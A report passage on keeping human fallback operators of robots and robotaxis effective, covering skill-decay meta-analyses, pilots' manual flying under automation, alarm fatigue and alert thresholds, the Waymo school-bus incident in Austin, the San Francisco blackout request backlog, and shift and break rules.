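| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

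Physical skills held up well for the first week, but the 1998 figures, which include tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, show a large loss by then. Neither column rises steadily. People are unlikely to forget more in ten days than in two months, so the figures probably vary because researchers tested different tasks over each interval. A manager should not base a retraining date on any single row.

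Tatel then added studies published up to 2022 and estimated the loss per month. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. The average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers scored accuracy, and by 0.06 when they scored speed or a mixture of the two. People who didn't use a skill regularly lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed scores.

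These are the best general estimates available, but they are of little use for predicting decay in any particular task. In the thesis, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy and 5% for speed. The data also include few long gaps, with only 14 of the 493 lasting more than a year and nearly half lasting less than a week.

The true losses may be larger than the averages. In 378 of the 1,352 results in the thesis, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these gaps lasted a week or less, so the test may have given people more practice, but 122 were longer. Tatel suggests that some people relearned the skill during the test. A remote driver who hits the kerb on the first of ten test drives and completes the other nine perfectly gets a good average, but only the first drive shows how they would have performed in live operation.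 Some people may also have slowed down to avoid mistakes, so their accuracy may overstate their skill. Others probably had chances to practise that the researchers did not report.

### Which skills fade fastest

Overlearning, or training beyond the point of first success, seems to protect a skill from decay. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur's group found little evidence of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to show how far people had overlearned. Tatel doubts that overlearning matters much for complex jobs, because few trainees practise until the skill becomes automatic. An operator who has just passed a qualifying test is probably far from that point.

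Mental skills generally fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 analysis, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on mainly cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. Wang and colleagues (2013), who looked only at training relevant to workplaces, found a loss of 0.35 on highly cognitive tasks and a slight improvement on highly physical ones.

The evidence on whether continuous or step-by-step skills decay faster is less consistent. Steering is continuous because the driver keeps adjusting to the vehicle, while restarting a robot is step-by-step, with a fixed sequence and a clear end. Early reviews concluded that people retain continuous skills better, perhaps because the many small corrections in each attempt give more practice. Arthur's group found the reverse, but most of their continuous tasks were also cognitive, which may explain the result. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill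 Decay in Organizational Training* again found greater decay in step-by-step tasks, and also in more cognitively demanding tasks and after longer gaps. In Tatel's larger collection, continuous skills were clearly retained better only when the score combined speed and accuracy.

The confusion arises partly because real jobs involve both kinds of control. A surgeon carries out some steps in a fixed order and constantly adjusts during others. A remote driver may likewise have to follow a procedure to take control before steering. Waymo's 2 mph shoulder tool depends mainly on memory and judgement. If the general pattern holds, operators will lose those abilities sooner than their steering skill.

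Tatel's results suggest that people retain complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because learning them takes more effort. But the simple tasks were often artificial laboratory exercises, and people lost accuracy on such exercises 0.11 standard deviations a month faster than on real-world tasks. This makes it hard to tell whether simplicity or artificiality caused the faster forgetting.

People who had some chance to perform the task during the gap lost accuracy 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly than people with no reported chance, but there was no clear benefit for speed. Some of these chances were earlier tests in the same study, so a few real interventions a year may help more than one would expect from so few.

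A test that differs from the training can also make a skill look more decayed than it is. Tatel found that measured skill tended to fall faster when researchers scored something other than what they had told people to aim for, such as speed after asking for accuracy. Tatel thinks this mostly reflects how people chose to balance speed and accuracy. A company that trains remote drivers to be careful and then times them after a three-month gap could therefore overestimate how much their skill has decayed.

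### Airline pilots and the autopilot

Like busy fallback operators, airline pilots work regularly but don't use some of their skills on duty, because the autopilot does most of the flying.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) compared two groups of pilots chosen to differ as much as possible in recent practice. The airline scheduled almost all of them for the test as part of their duties, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. In the simulator, the autopilot failed during an early-morning approach to Munich, and the pilots had to land by hand using basic instruments.

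| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had over four times as much experience but flew less accurately. However, they were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their last two simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the number of recent landings.

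*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger experiment, dealt with part of this problem. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted accuracy best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was also a significantly stronger predictor than total experience or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, which analysed how pilots moved the control stick, also found a relationship between fine control and recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

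Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had already found something similar within a single fleet. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autopilot. They had to follow a radio beam towards the runway, then abandon the landing and climb away because of low cloud. In the previous month they had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand, averaging three.

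Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month kept a steadier airspeed on the approach. The correlation was 0.44, which would account for about a fifth of the differences in steadiness between pilots. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations could be due to chance, but this one was strong enough that chance is unlikely. Pilots who had spent more of their careers in older, less automated airliners made smaller control movements in parts of the exercise, but they did not keep the aircraft closer to its intended path or speed.

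None of these studies tested the same pilots before and after a gap in practice. Recent practice may have made pilots better, but pilots who already flew well may also have been more willing to switch off the autopilot. Ebbatson suggested that attitudes to risk may affect how often pilots practise, and recommended following individual pilots as they move to more automated aircraft.

Pilots' opinions of their own skills are not a good substitute for such a study. Haslbeck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots rated themselves higher than they performed and flew below the standard required for certification. In Ebbatson's sample, however, 77% thought that automation had worsened their flying. Remote operators may also overestimate how ready they are.

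### Flying by hand and working out where you are

Another experiment examined the physical and mental parts of flying separately. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. All had practised flying on basic instruments extensively during their first training, but only two still did so at least sometimes with all the automatic aids off.

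The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. While arriving at the airport without automatic guidance, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses. They missed 15% of speed targets and 10% of altitude targets, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but these differences were not statistically significant.

Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to use older radio equipment instead of the flight computer and its moving map. All but one could tune the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to operate it, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error.

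The researchers also introduced faulty instruments and switched off the warnings that normally identify them. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often did not work out what. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, even though other altimeters were correct. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

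Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and triggered more stall warnings. Perhaps pilots who habitually stop following the flight when the automation is on lose the ability to follow it unaided. The correlation can't establish this, because a distractible pilot might do worse without having lost any skill. The experiment also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so the difference between their hand-flying and navigation is only indirect evidence of decay. But a 1971 study found a similar difference when it tested people before and after four months without flying. They kept most of their control skills but lost much of their ability to carry out procedures.

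### What this means for Bainbridge's claim

Bainbridge expected that experts who had spent a long time monitoring would fly an aircraft or run a plant like novices. The evidence from pilots suggests that this overstates the loss of physical control skills, at least in people who once learned them thoroughly. The 747 pilots did not make the aircraft swing back and forth across its course.

Bainbridge's claim about the size and timing of corrections has stronger support. In Ebbatson's study, pilots with less recent practice tended to make more vigorous control movements and let their airspeed vary more. They could still fly the approach, but less smoothly. Bainbridge's claim that unused knowledge becomes harder to retrieve also has better support now.

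For a fallback operator, losing fine control may matter less than losing mental skills. At 2 mph, an operator has time to correct clumsy steering, but the low speed does not protect the car if the operator has misread the street. Fine control would matter more for a robot arm holding something fragile, or for any vehicle driven remotely at ordinary road speeds.

### Remote operation and a warning from medicine

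None of the studies above tested a fallback operator. Tatel sorted tasks into groups such as medicine, sport, and military and transport work, but had no separate group for remote operation. The results therefore include no decay rate for remote driving, drones, robotic surgery or direct teleoperation of an arm.

Applying pilots' rate of skill decay to remote operators would be risky because remote control involves skills that pilots don't need, such as steering despite network delay or judging depth from video. Operators don't practice these skills in everyday life, so the skills could fade faster than ordinary steering, but this is an untested guess.

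A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) comes closer to the work of an operator who approves or corrects a machine's suggestions. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

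If the AI caused this drop, experienced doctors became worse at searching unaided within three months, even though they kept doing colonoscopies both with and without the AI. They may have come to expect a prompt and searched less carefully when none came. That would be a change of habit rather than forgetting, and more unaided examinations might not correct it.

But the study could not show that the AI was responsible. The researchers did not assign centres or patients at random, and had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. Critics also pointed to the workload, which rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors might find fewer growths for that reason alone. A trial that randomised when each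 centre received the AI, and tested unaided detection throughout, would give a much clearer answer.

### Drawing a decay curve

A company that wants to know how long an operator can safely go without using a skill needs a curve that links performance to days idle. A simple one, used here only as an illustration, is:

**performance = (1 + days idle)^(−b)**

Performance starts at 100% on the day of the last use, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly it falls. With *b* = 0.1, performance is about 79% after 10 days and 63% after 100. In the invented fleet, better software lengthened the average gap between an operator's uses of direct control from 10 days to 100, so an operator taking control after an average gap would perform at about 63% instead of 79%.

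None of the figures in this table is a measured result.

| Days idle | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 79% | 62% |
| 30 | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 100 | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 365 | 74% | 55% | 31% |

Small changes in the exponent *b* greatly change how often operators need to practice. If the company wants performance to stay above 80%, an operator can go about 86 days without practice when *b* is 0.05, 8 days when it is 0.1 and 2 days when it is 0.2. An estimate of *b* that is wrong by a factor of two could therefore make the practice interval wrong by a factor of four or even ten. Since mental and physical skills fade at different rates, each important duty needs its own exponent.

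The meta-analyses can't supply these exponents because they measure skill loss in standard deviations, while the curve gives a percentage of the operator's starting score. Suppose freshly trained operators average 80 points on a test. Losing one standard deviation leaves the average operator with 88% of the starting score if the standard deviation is 10 points, but 75% if it is 20 points.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. This curve falls steeply and then flattens, so the operator loses more in the first 10 days than in the following 90. Tatel tried both curves and straight lines. Curves fitted no better for speed and mixed scores. They fitted better for accuracy but implied that people sometimes regain a skill without using it, so Tatel reported a straight line. That line starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations at zero months, which may reflect a rapid early drop that a straight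 line can't show.

The choice of curve shape can matter as much as the data. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, an Australian defence report written to help predict the army's training needs, found that the way a model represents learning and retention greatly influences its results. Suppose an operator scores 85% of the original mark after 30 idle days. The curve above then has an exponent of about 0.047 and predicts 80% after 100 days. A straight line through the same two points predicts 50%, and one test can't show which prediction is right.

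A company could estimate how fast a skill decays by testing separate groups of operators after, say, 10, 30 and 100 days without using the skill. Testing the same people each time would give them practice and make the skill look more durable than it is. The company should score the first attempt on its own, since later attempts include relearning, and record speed and accuracy separately. Any operator who used the skill in a real intervention during the gap would belong in a different group. For a hazardous task, the 100-day group should include only operators the company has taken off that duty.

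The acceptable amount of loss depends on what the lost points reflect, even when the decay curve is well measured. A drop to 80% of an earlier score might be harmless if the operator was slower to start while the robot was parked, and unacceptable if the operator had more collisions.

### Skills the operator never had

Retention studies measure how far people fall from the level they reached in training, so they reveal little about someone who never reached a useful level. This limitation will matter more as companies hire people who have never operated the robots by hand.

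Suppose two operators each score 60 out of 100 on a remote-driving test. One scored 90 at qualification and has not driven for a year. The other joined after remote driving had become rare, had one brief lesson and has never scored above 60. The first may recover quickly with some practice, as the early typing experiments suggest, but the second never fully learned the skill and needs the full course. The second operator's scores would show no decline over time, which a manager might mistake for excellent retention.

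The most reassuring finding about pilots, that their hand-flying holds up well, also depends on early training. All 16 Boeing 747 pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments before automation took over the task. The result may not apply to pilots who get less of that training, or to a remote operator who goes straight from a short course to approving a robot's plans.

A poor result years after qualification could mean that the operator has forgotten the skill or that nobody ever taught it properly. A company can tell which only if it keeps each operator's score on each duty at qualification.

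## Setting help requests and alarms so that operators still respond

Operators get out of practice when robots rarely request help, but may stop taking requests seriously if they come constantly. Alarm fatigue means slower, rarer or more careless responses after many alerts that needed no action. Despite its name, rest doesn't cure it, because operators still remember the false alerts after a break. A company therefore needs to know what share of its alerts are right. When problems are rare, that share can be very low even with a good detector.

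### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Suppose software checks every robot once a minute for signs of trouble. It catches 98% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of normal minutes. One minute in 1,000 contains a real problem. For a fleet of 100 robots, each working 1,000 minutes a day, the software runs 100,000 checks a day. It catches 98 of the 100 real problems, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal minutes. Operators get 5,093 alerts a day, and only about 2% of them are for real problems.

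The general formula is:

**share of alerts that are right = (H × p) ÷ [H × p + F × (1 − p)]**

Here *H* is the detector's hit rate, *F* its false-alarm rate and *p* the share of moments with a real problem. Engineers call the result the positive predictive value. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that this value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. In their laboratory work, people responded more slowly when the value was low.

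The obvious remedy is to require more evidence before the detector raises an alert. The next table shows the downside of doing this in the invented fleet. It uses the same normal-curve model that separates an observer's sensitivity from the response criterion, and keeps the detector's sensitivity constant.

| Normal minutes wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Real problems caught, out of 100 | Real problems missed | Share of alerts that are right |
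|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 73 | 27 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 49 | 51 | 83% |

The strictest setting gives operators alerts they can trust, but it misses half the problems. With on-request support, nobody monitors the robots between alerts, so a missed problem may last until a passer-by phones the company.

The best setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The loosest setting produces about 51 false alerts for each real one, so checking them all is worthwhile only if missing a problem is more than 51 times as bad as making an unnecessary check. It probably is when a robot is rolling into traffic, but probably not when one is waiting behind a dustbin. The calculation also depends on operators still checking properly after thousands of false alerts, which is the most doubtful assumption.

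A company can avoid some of this trade-off by improving the detector, but the improvement has to be large. For the software in the example to catch 98% of problems and have half its alerts be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one normal minute in 1,000, 50 times fewer than before. It may be easier to run the check only when trouble is more likely. If the same software checked only robots that had stopped unexpectedly, and one such stop in 20 was a real problem, about half its alerts would be correct. The company would then need a separate check for robots that fail while moving.

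### How people respond to unreliable alarms

People seem to adjust their responses fairly closely to how reliable an alarm has been. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-control task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which they expected alarms to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

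Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because answering a random quarter of the alarms means answering only a quarter of the real ones. A remote operator can usually look at the camera feed first and should do better. The students also had another task competing for their attention, and their responses had no real consequences. The experiment is good evidence that people notice how reliable an alarm is, but it doesn't show how operators would respond to alerts that are right 2% of the time.

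False alarms and missed failures harm operators' performance in different ways. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. In two experiments with a simulated drone, people whose alerting aid gave false alarms handled system failures less well, while people whose aid missed failures did worse on their other tasks, presumably because they kept checking for failures themselves.

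Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. In another experiment, misses also reduced compliance somewhat. Either way, a company that sends its operators many false requests shouldn't assume that they still trust the system when it is silent.

Ignoring false alarms can also free up attention. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied less with alerts as false ones became more common, and they performed better on the task they were doing at the same time. An operator who is already helping one robot may sensibly ignore a doubtful alert about another, but risks ignoring a real one too.

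### Hospitals and air traffic control

Hospitals have the best-known alarm problem. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors at 77 intensive-care beds. Most were silent messages, but about 187 a day per bed made a sound. The team examined nearly 13,000 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged about 89% of them false.

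Hospitals can cut these numbers drastically. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a Boston ward where many heart-rate warnings reset themselves when the reading returned to normal. The ward replaced them with alarms that a nurse had to check and deal with each time. Audible alarms fell by 89%, and staff reported no harm from missed events. Because this was a before-and-after pilot on one ward, it shows more clearly that a hospital can remove most of its alarms than that nurses then respond better to the rest.

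The main challenge to the "cry wolf" account comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from actual operations warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one or respond late, and they had often acted before the alert sounded.

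That last finding may explain the result. The controllers were already following the aircraft, so they could compare each alert with what they knew. An operator who responds only to help requests has much less to compare each one with. The finding is therefore more reassuring for companies whose staff continuously watch a few robots.

A rate of 47% is also moderate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route control were nuisances. They inferred this partly from how long alerts lasted and whether controllers responded, so their figures aren't directly comparable with a count of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African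 airspace to be false. Those alerts came over 11 months, or about one a day, so even infrequent alerts can be mostly false.

### Requests that resolve themselves

Nobody appears to have published a study of alarm fatigue among working robotaxi, delivery-robot or warehouse-robot operators. In the Coventry experiment, people nearly always sent help when a vehicle requested it, but the sessions were too short for anyone to tire of the requests.

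Waymo's cars resolve most of their own requests before an agent answers, which could make agents less likely to respond. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a car may send a request as an extra safeguard even when it can confidently proceed. This is reassuring from an engineering point of view because few cars depend on a quick reply.

Waymo has published nothing about what agents learn from this, so their reactions can only be inferred. An agent who repeatedly studies a scene and then finds that the car has moved on could reasonably conclude that requests aren't urgent, or that a careless answer does no harm because the car usually works things out anyway. Either conclusion would be right most of the time but wrong for the cars that are still waiting, which are probably the harder cases. Boston's self-resetting heart alarms posed a similar problem, since a nurse who waited would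 often find that the alarm had stopped.

Waymo's agents may not behave this way. Its software assigns each request to a particular agent, so agents have less opportunity to ignore one than Bliss's students did. Waymo also grades their answers. If agents in such a system do become habituated, managers will probably see it more in hasty answers than in unanswered requests.

### The school bus in Austin

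The clearest known case of a wrong answer occurred on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its preliminary account of investigation HWY26FH007, describes how a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

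An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction stopped, as Texas law requires. It was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to its remote assistance team. Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. A car behind it did the same, and there was no collision.

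*Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) describes the Waymo as behind the bus, but the NTSB says the two vehicles were facing in opposite directions.

Nobody has shown that fatigue, workload or habituation played any part. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released the account in March 2026. It did not report how long the agent took to answer, how long they had been working or how many similar questions they had handled that morning. The error happened at 8:55 a.m. Michigan time, not in the middle of the night, but the agent could still have been tired.

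The two explanations that Senator Edward J. Markey's staff raised, a missing US driving licence and an outdated picture, now seem less likely. The Waymo agents his office found working without a US licence were overseas. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car set off, so even a slightly old picture should have shown them.

The wording of the question may have mattered, because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A "No" could mean that the agent mistook the bus for something else, or recognised it but missed the signals. The agent could also have taken a cue from the four cars that had already driven past. The recorded answer doesn't show which of these happened, so Waymo would need the agent's explanation to know what to correct.

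The two possible errors also had very different consequences. The car was already stopped, so a wrong "Yes" would have wasted perhaps a minute, but the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and his staff cite this case as a reason to doubt that. One possible explanation is that a car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, but has less to check an answer against when it asked because it was uncertain about the scene.

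This was one of a series of school-bus violations, and it would be wrong to blame remote agents for all of them. International Business Times reports that Austin's school district documented 19 in the 2025 school year. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix a defect that could make cars pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. The road-safety regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

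### Too many requests at once

Even operators who take requests seriously can respond slowly when the queue is too long. On 20 December 2025 a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon and caused no notable trouble for hours. At around 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, and agents took longer to respond. Some cars sat at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes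 stops in ordinary traffic jams, not only waits for an agent. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

A queue like this can grow quickly. In an invented example, ten agents who take 30 seconds per answer can clear 20 requests a minute. If a blackout raises the flow from 10 requests a minute to 30, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes. In normal conditions these agents would have been idle half the time, so the risk would not have been visible in their average workload.

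Most of the questions were probably unnecessary. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment. They worked in smaller outages, but the company had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the result an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software (Fortune, 2025), which seems fair.

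### Comparing the remedies

Grading alerts by urgency helps operators see which requests matter most. In the fleet from the first example, the software could label an alert "urgent" if it passed the 0.1% threshold and "routine" if it passed only the 5% one. Operators would get about 173 urgent alerts a day and could take them seriously, because 42% would be right. The other 4,920 alerts would contain the remaining 25 real problems, so only about one routine alert in 200 would be right. Grading therefore concentrates alarm fatigue in the routine alerts without removing it. It is worth doing only if the company also decides how to handle those alerts, for example by having the robot stop and check again before it involves anyone. Urgency should also depend on what the robot is doing. A car that can proceed without an answer should send a less urgent signal than one blocking a lane.

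Bundling means combining many related requests into one. Since the blackout, Waymo can mark a region as having no power so that its cars can send fewer requests there. It has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can act before a backlog forms. Waymo has published no results from a later outage of similar size.

Bundling could also help when stuck robots are in one another's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others, and that clearing them could mean moving particular cars first. This is difficult if each agent sees only one car at a time. But with bundling, one wrong answer can affect the entire group. A wrong decision about a region could misdirect hundreds of cars, rather than the one misdirected by the agent in Michigan, so a second person should approve such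 decisions.

Requests should also expire when the robot no longer needs an answer, so that agents don't spend time on old questions while new ones wait. But if requests often expire while agents are working on them, agents may learn to wait and see whether the robot still needs help before they respond. A short delay before sending would avoid that. Suppose a fleet produces 1,000 requests a day and 800 of them resolve on their own within five seconds. If each robot waited five seconds before sending, agents would receive only the 200 requests that needed them, but would answer each one five seconds later. That trade-off is worthwhile for a parked delivery robot but not for a car stopped on a fast road.

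Showing the robot's reason for asking should help an operator who has no prior context. Motional's requests already include a description of the situation, and according to Zoox's letter, its staff can see what the car detects and what it intends to do. An operator who knows that the robot is unsure about a flashing light will look at the light. However, if the robot also proposes a plan, the operator may approve it out of habit. For the few questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, it may be better to show the reason first and withhold the plan until the operator has reported what is in the scene. The Austin question could be split into two, "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its lights flashing or its stop arms out?", and the car could stay stopped unless a second agent agreed that it was free to go. None of the seven companies has published a test of such a design.

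Of these remedies, only audits would directly detect careless answers. Tesla reviews selected sessions every week, and Waymo checks samples of its agents' work for quality and discusses it with them monthly. But random samples consist mostly of easy requests. If one proposal in 100 is bad, a random sample of 50 answers has about a 60% chance of containing no bad proposals, in which case an agent who approves everything would appear to make no mistakes.

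The sample should therefore include more of the answers that came unusually fast and more of those that allowed a stopped robot to proceed. A company can determine what counts as unusually fast by timing careful agents on recorded scenes of each type, because some checks, such as confirming that a cabin is empty, take little time. An answer given sooner than anyone could have examined the picture is suspect even if it was correct. Waymo's measure of handling time could help identify such answers if managers looked for ones that were too fast as well as too slow.

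The penalty for mistakes also affects what an audit can uncover. Waymo immediately decertifies agents who make a mistake until they have had remedial training. This keeps struggling agents away from live cars, but it may also discourage agents from reporting errors nobody else has noticed. Aurora has a non-retaliation policy for staff who report safety concerns, which seems a better way to learn about a badly worded question before it leads to a car passing a school bus.

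## Choosing shifts, breaks and planted test events

Shifts, breaks and planted tests are easier to change than the software that alerts operators, because the robots and the operator's duties stay the same. Some of the best evidence on these measures comes from airport baggage screening, where people look for rare threats in a long series of X-ray images of mostly harmless bags.

### How long to watch before stopping

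EU rules let a screener inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. The screener then takes a ten-minute break or moves to another post at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) notes that the limit probably comes from vigilance experiments rather than studies of screeners, and describes two tests of longer sessions.

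In the first study, 71 professional screeners inspected images for an hour in a laboratory. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Detection did not decline in either group, and the breaks made no difference to it. The screeners without breaks did report more distress. Threats appeared in at least one image in eight, far more often than at an airport, so the result may not hold when almost nothing happens.

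The second test ran for four months at an airport. Screeners in a remote room could inspect images for up to an hour and stop sooner if they felt tired. On average they stopped after about 35 minutes. The share of test threats they caught fell during a session only when they inspected many images a minute. Buser cites an earlier airport study in which detection fell by two percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

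These results may make long sessions look safer than they are. Tired screeners could stop, so the data from later minutes came mostly from people who still felt able to continue. The effect of pace is still useful to managers because it suggests that operators are most likely to need breaks when requests pile up, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Managers may be tempted to postpone breaks at those times.

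An X-ray image also stays on the screen until the screener decides, much like a robot's request for approval. Live video keeps playing, so for remote monitoring it is safer to rely on the older laboratory finding that most of the decline comes within half an hour.

### Rest breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that a half-hour rest restored performance, but a company would need many extra staff to give everyone half an hour off after each half-hour watch. Much shorter breaks would be cheaper if they worked. In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that people who briefly switched to a second task twice during a watch showed no decline in performance. But the following year William Helton and Paul Russell argued that such brief mental breaks may not keep people focused. A company could try brief breaks at almost no cost, but shouldn't yet replace longer breaks with them.

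Rotation gives an operator a change of task instead of a rest. Someone who has watched video for half an hour might answer help requests, write up an incident or talk to riders. The main drawback is the handover, since the next person has to learn which robots are already in difficulty. Airports that have moved screening to remote rooms want longer sessions partly because staff lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. A robot operations centre can avoid this delay by putting its posts side by side. It should also let operators finish an open case before rotating, because the next person can easily misunderstand a half-solved problem.

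### What the companies told Senator Markey

In the letters to the senator, Aurora and three other companies gave details of their shifts.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and further breaks of unstated length, always away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours including breaks, daytime only | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
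| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of active work in the seat, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including a 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift | Agents can log out of the queue whenever they are tired |

Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave no shift lengths. None of the seven companies published results showing whether its rules keep operators alert or reduce mistakes. Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance operations, so the US has no equivalent of the EU's 20-minute limit for screeners.

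Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three on with four off, which averages 42 hours a week. Long shifts mean fewer handovers and more full days off to recover. But an operator with an hour's commute each way has only ten hours left between shifts for sleep and everything else. The screening studies can't show how such an operator would perform in the twelfth hour, because their sessions lasted about an hour at most.

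If Tesla's breaks are evenly spaced, its operators work for nearly two hours between them. That would be far too long for continuous monitoring, but Tesla's operators wait for help requests, so their schedule is not directly comparable with the EU limit. They can take extra breaks with a team lead's approval. May Mobility's rule is stricter and doesn't require tired operators to ask for a break.

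Waymo's rule is the closest to the airport trial, in which screeners chose when to stop. When an agent logs out, the software immediately stops assigning them requests. This works only if agents notice their own fatigue and feel free to act on it. Waymo also measures how quickly they handle requests, which might discourage them from logging out. The company could check whether agents use the option by counting how often they log out, especially towards the end of the night shift, though a count near zero wouldn't show that nobody is tired.

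### Night work

People are usually sleepiest in the small hours, and daytime sleep tends to be shorter than sleep at night. A break can interrupt a monotonous shift but can't make up for lost sleep. The simplest remedy is not to run robots at night, though many businesses would find that too expensive.

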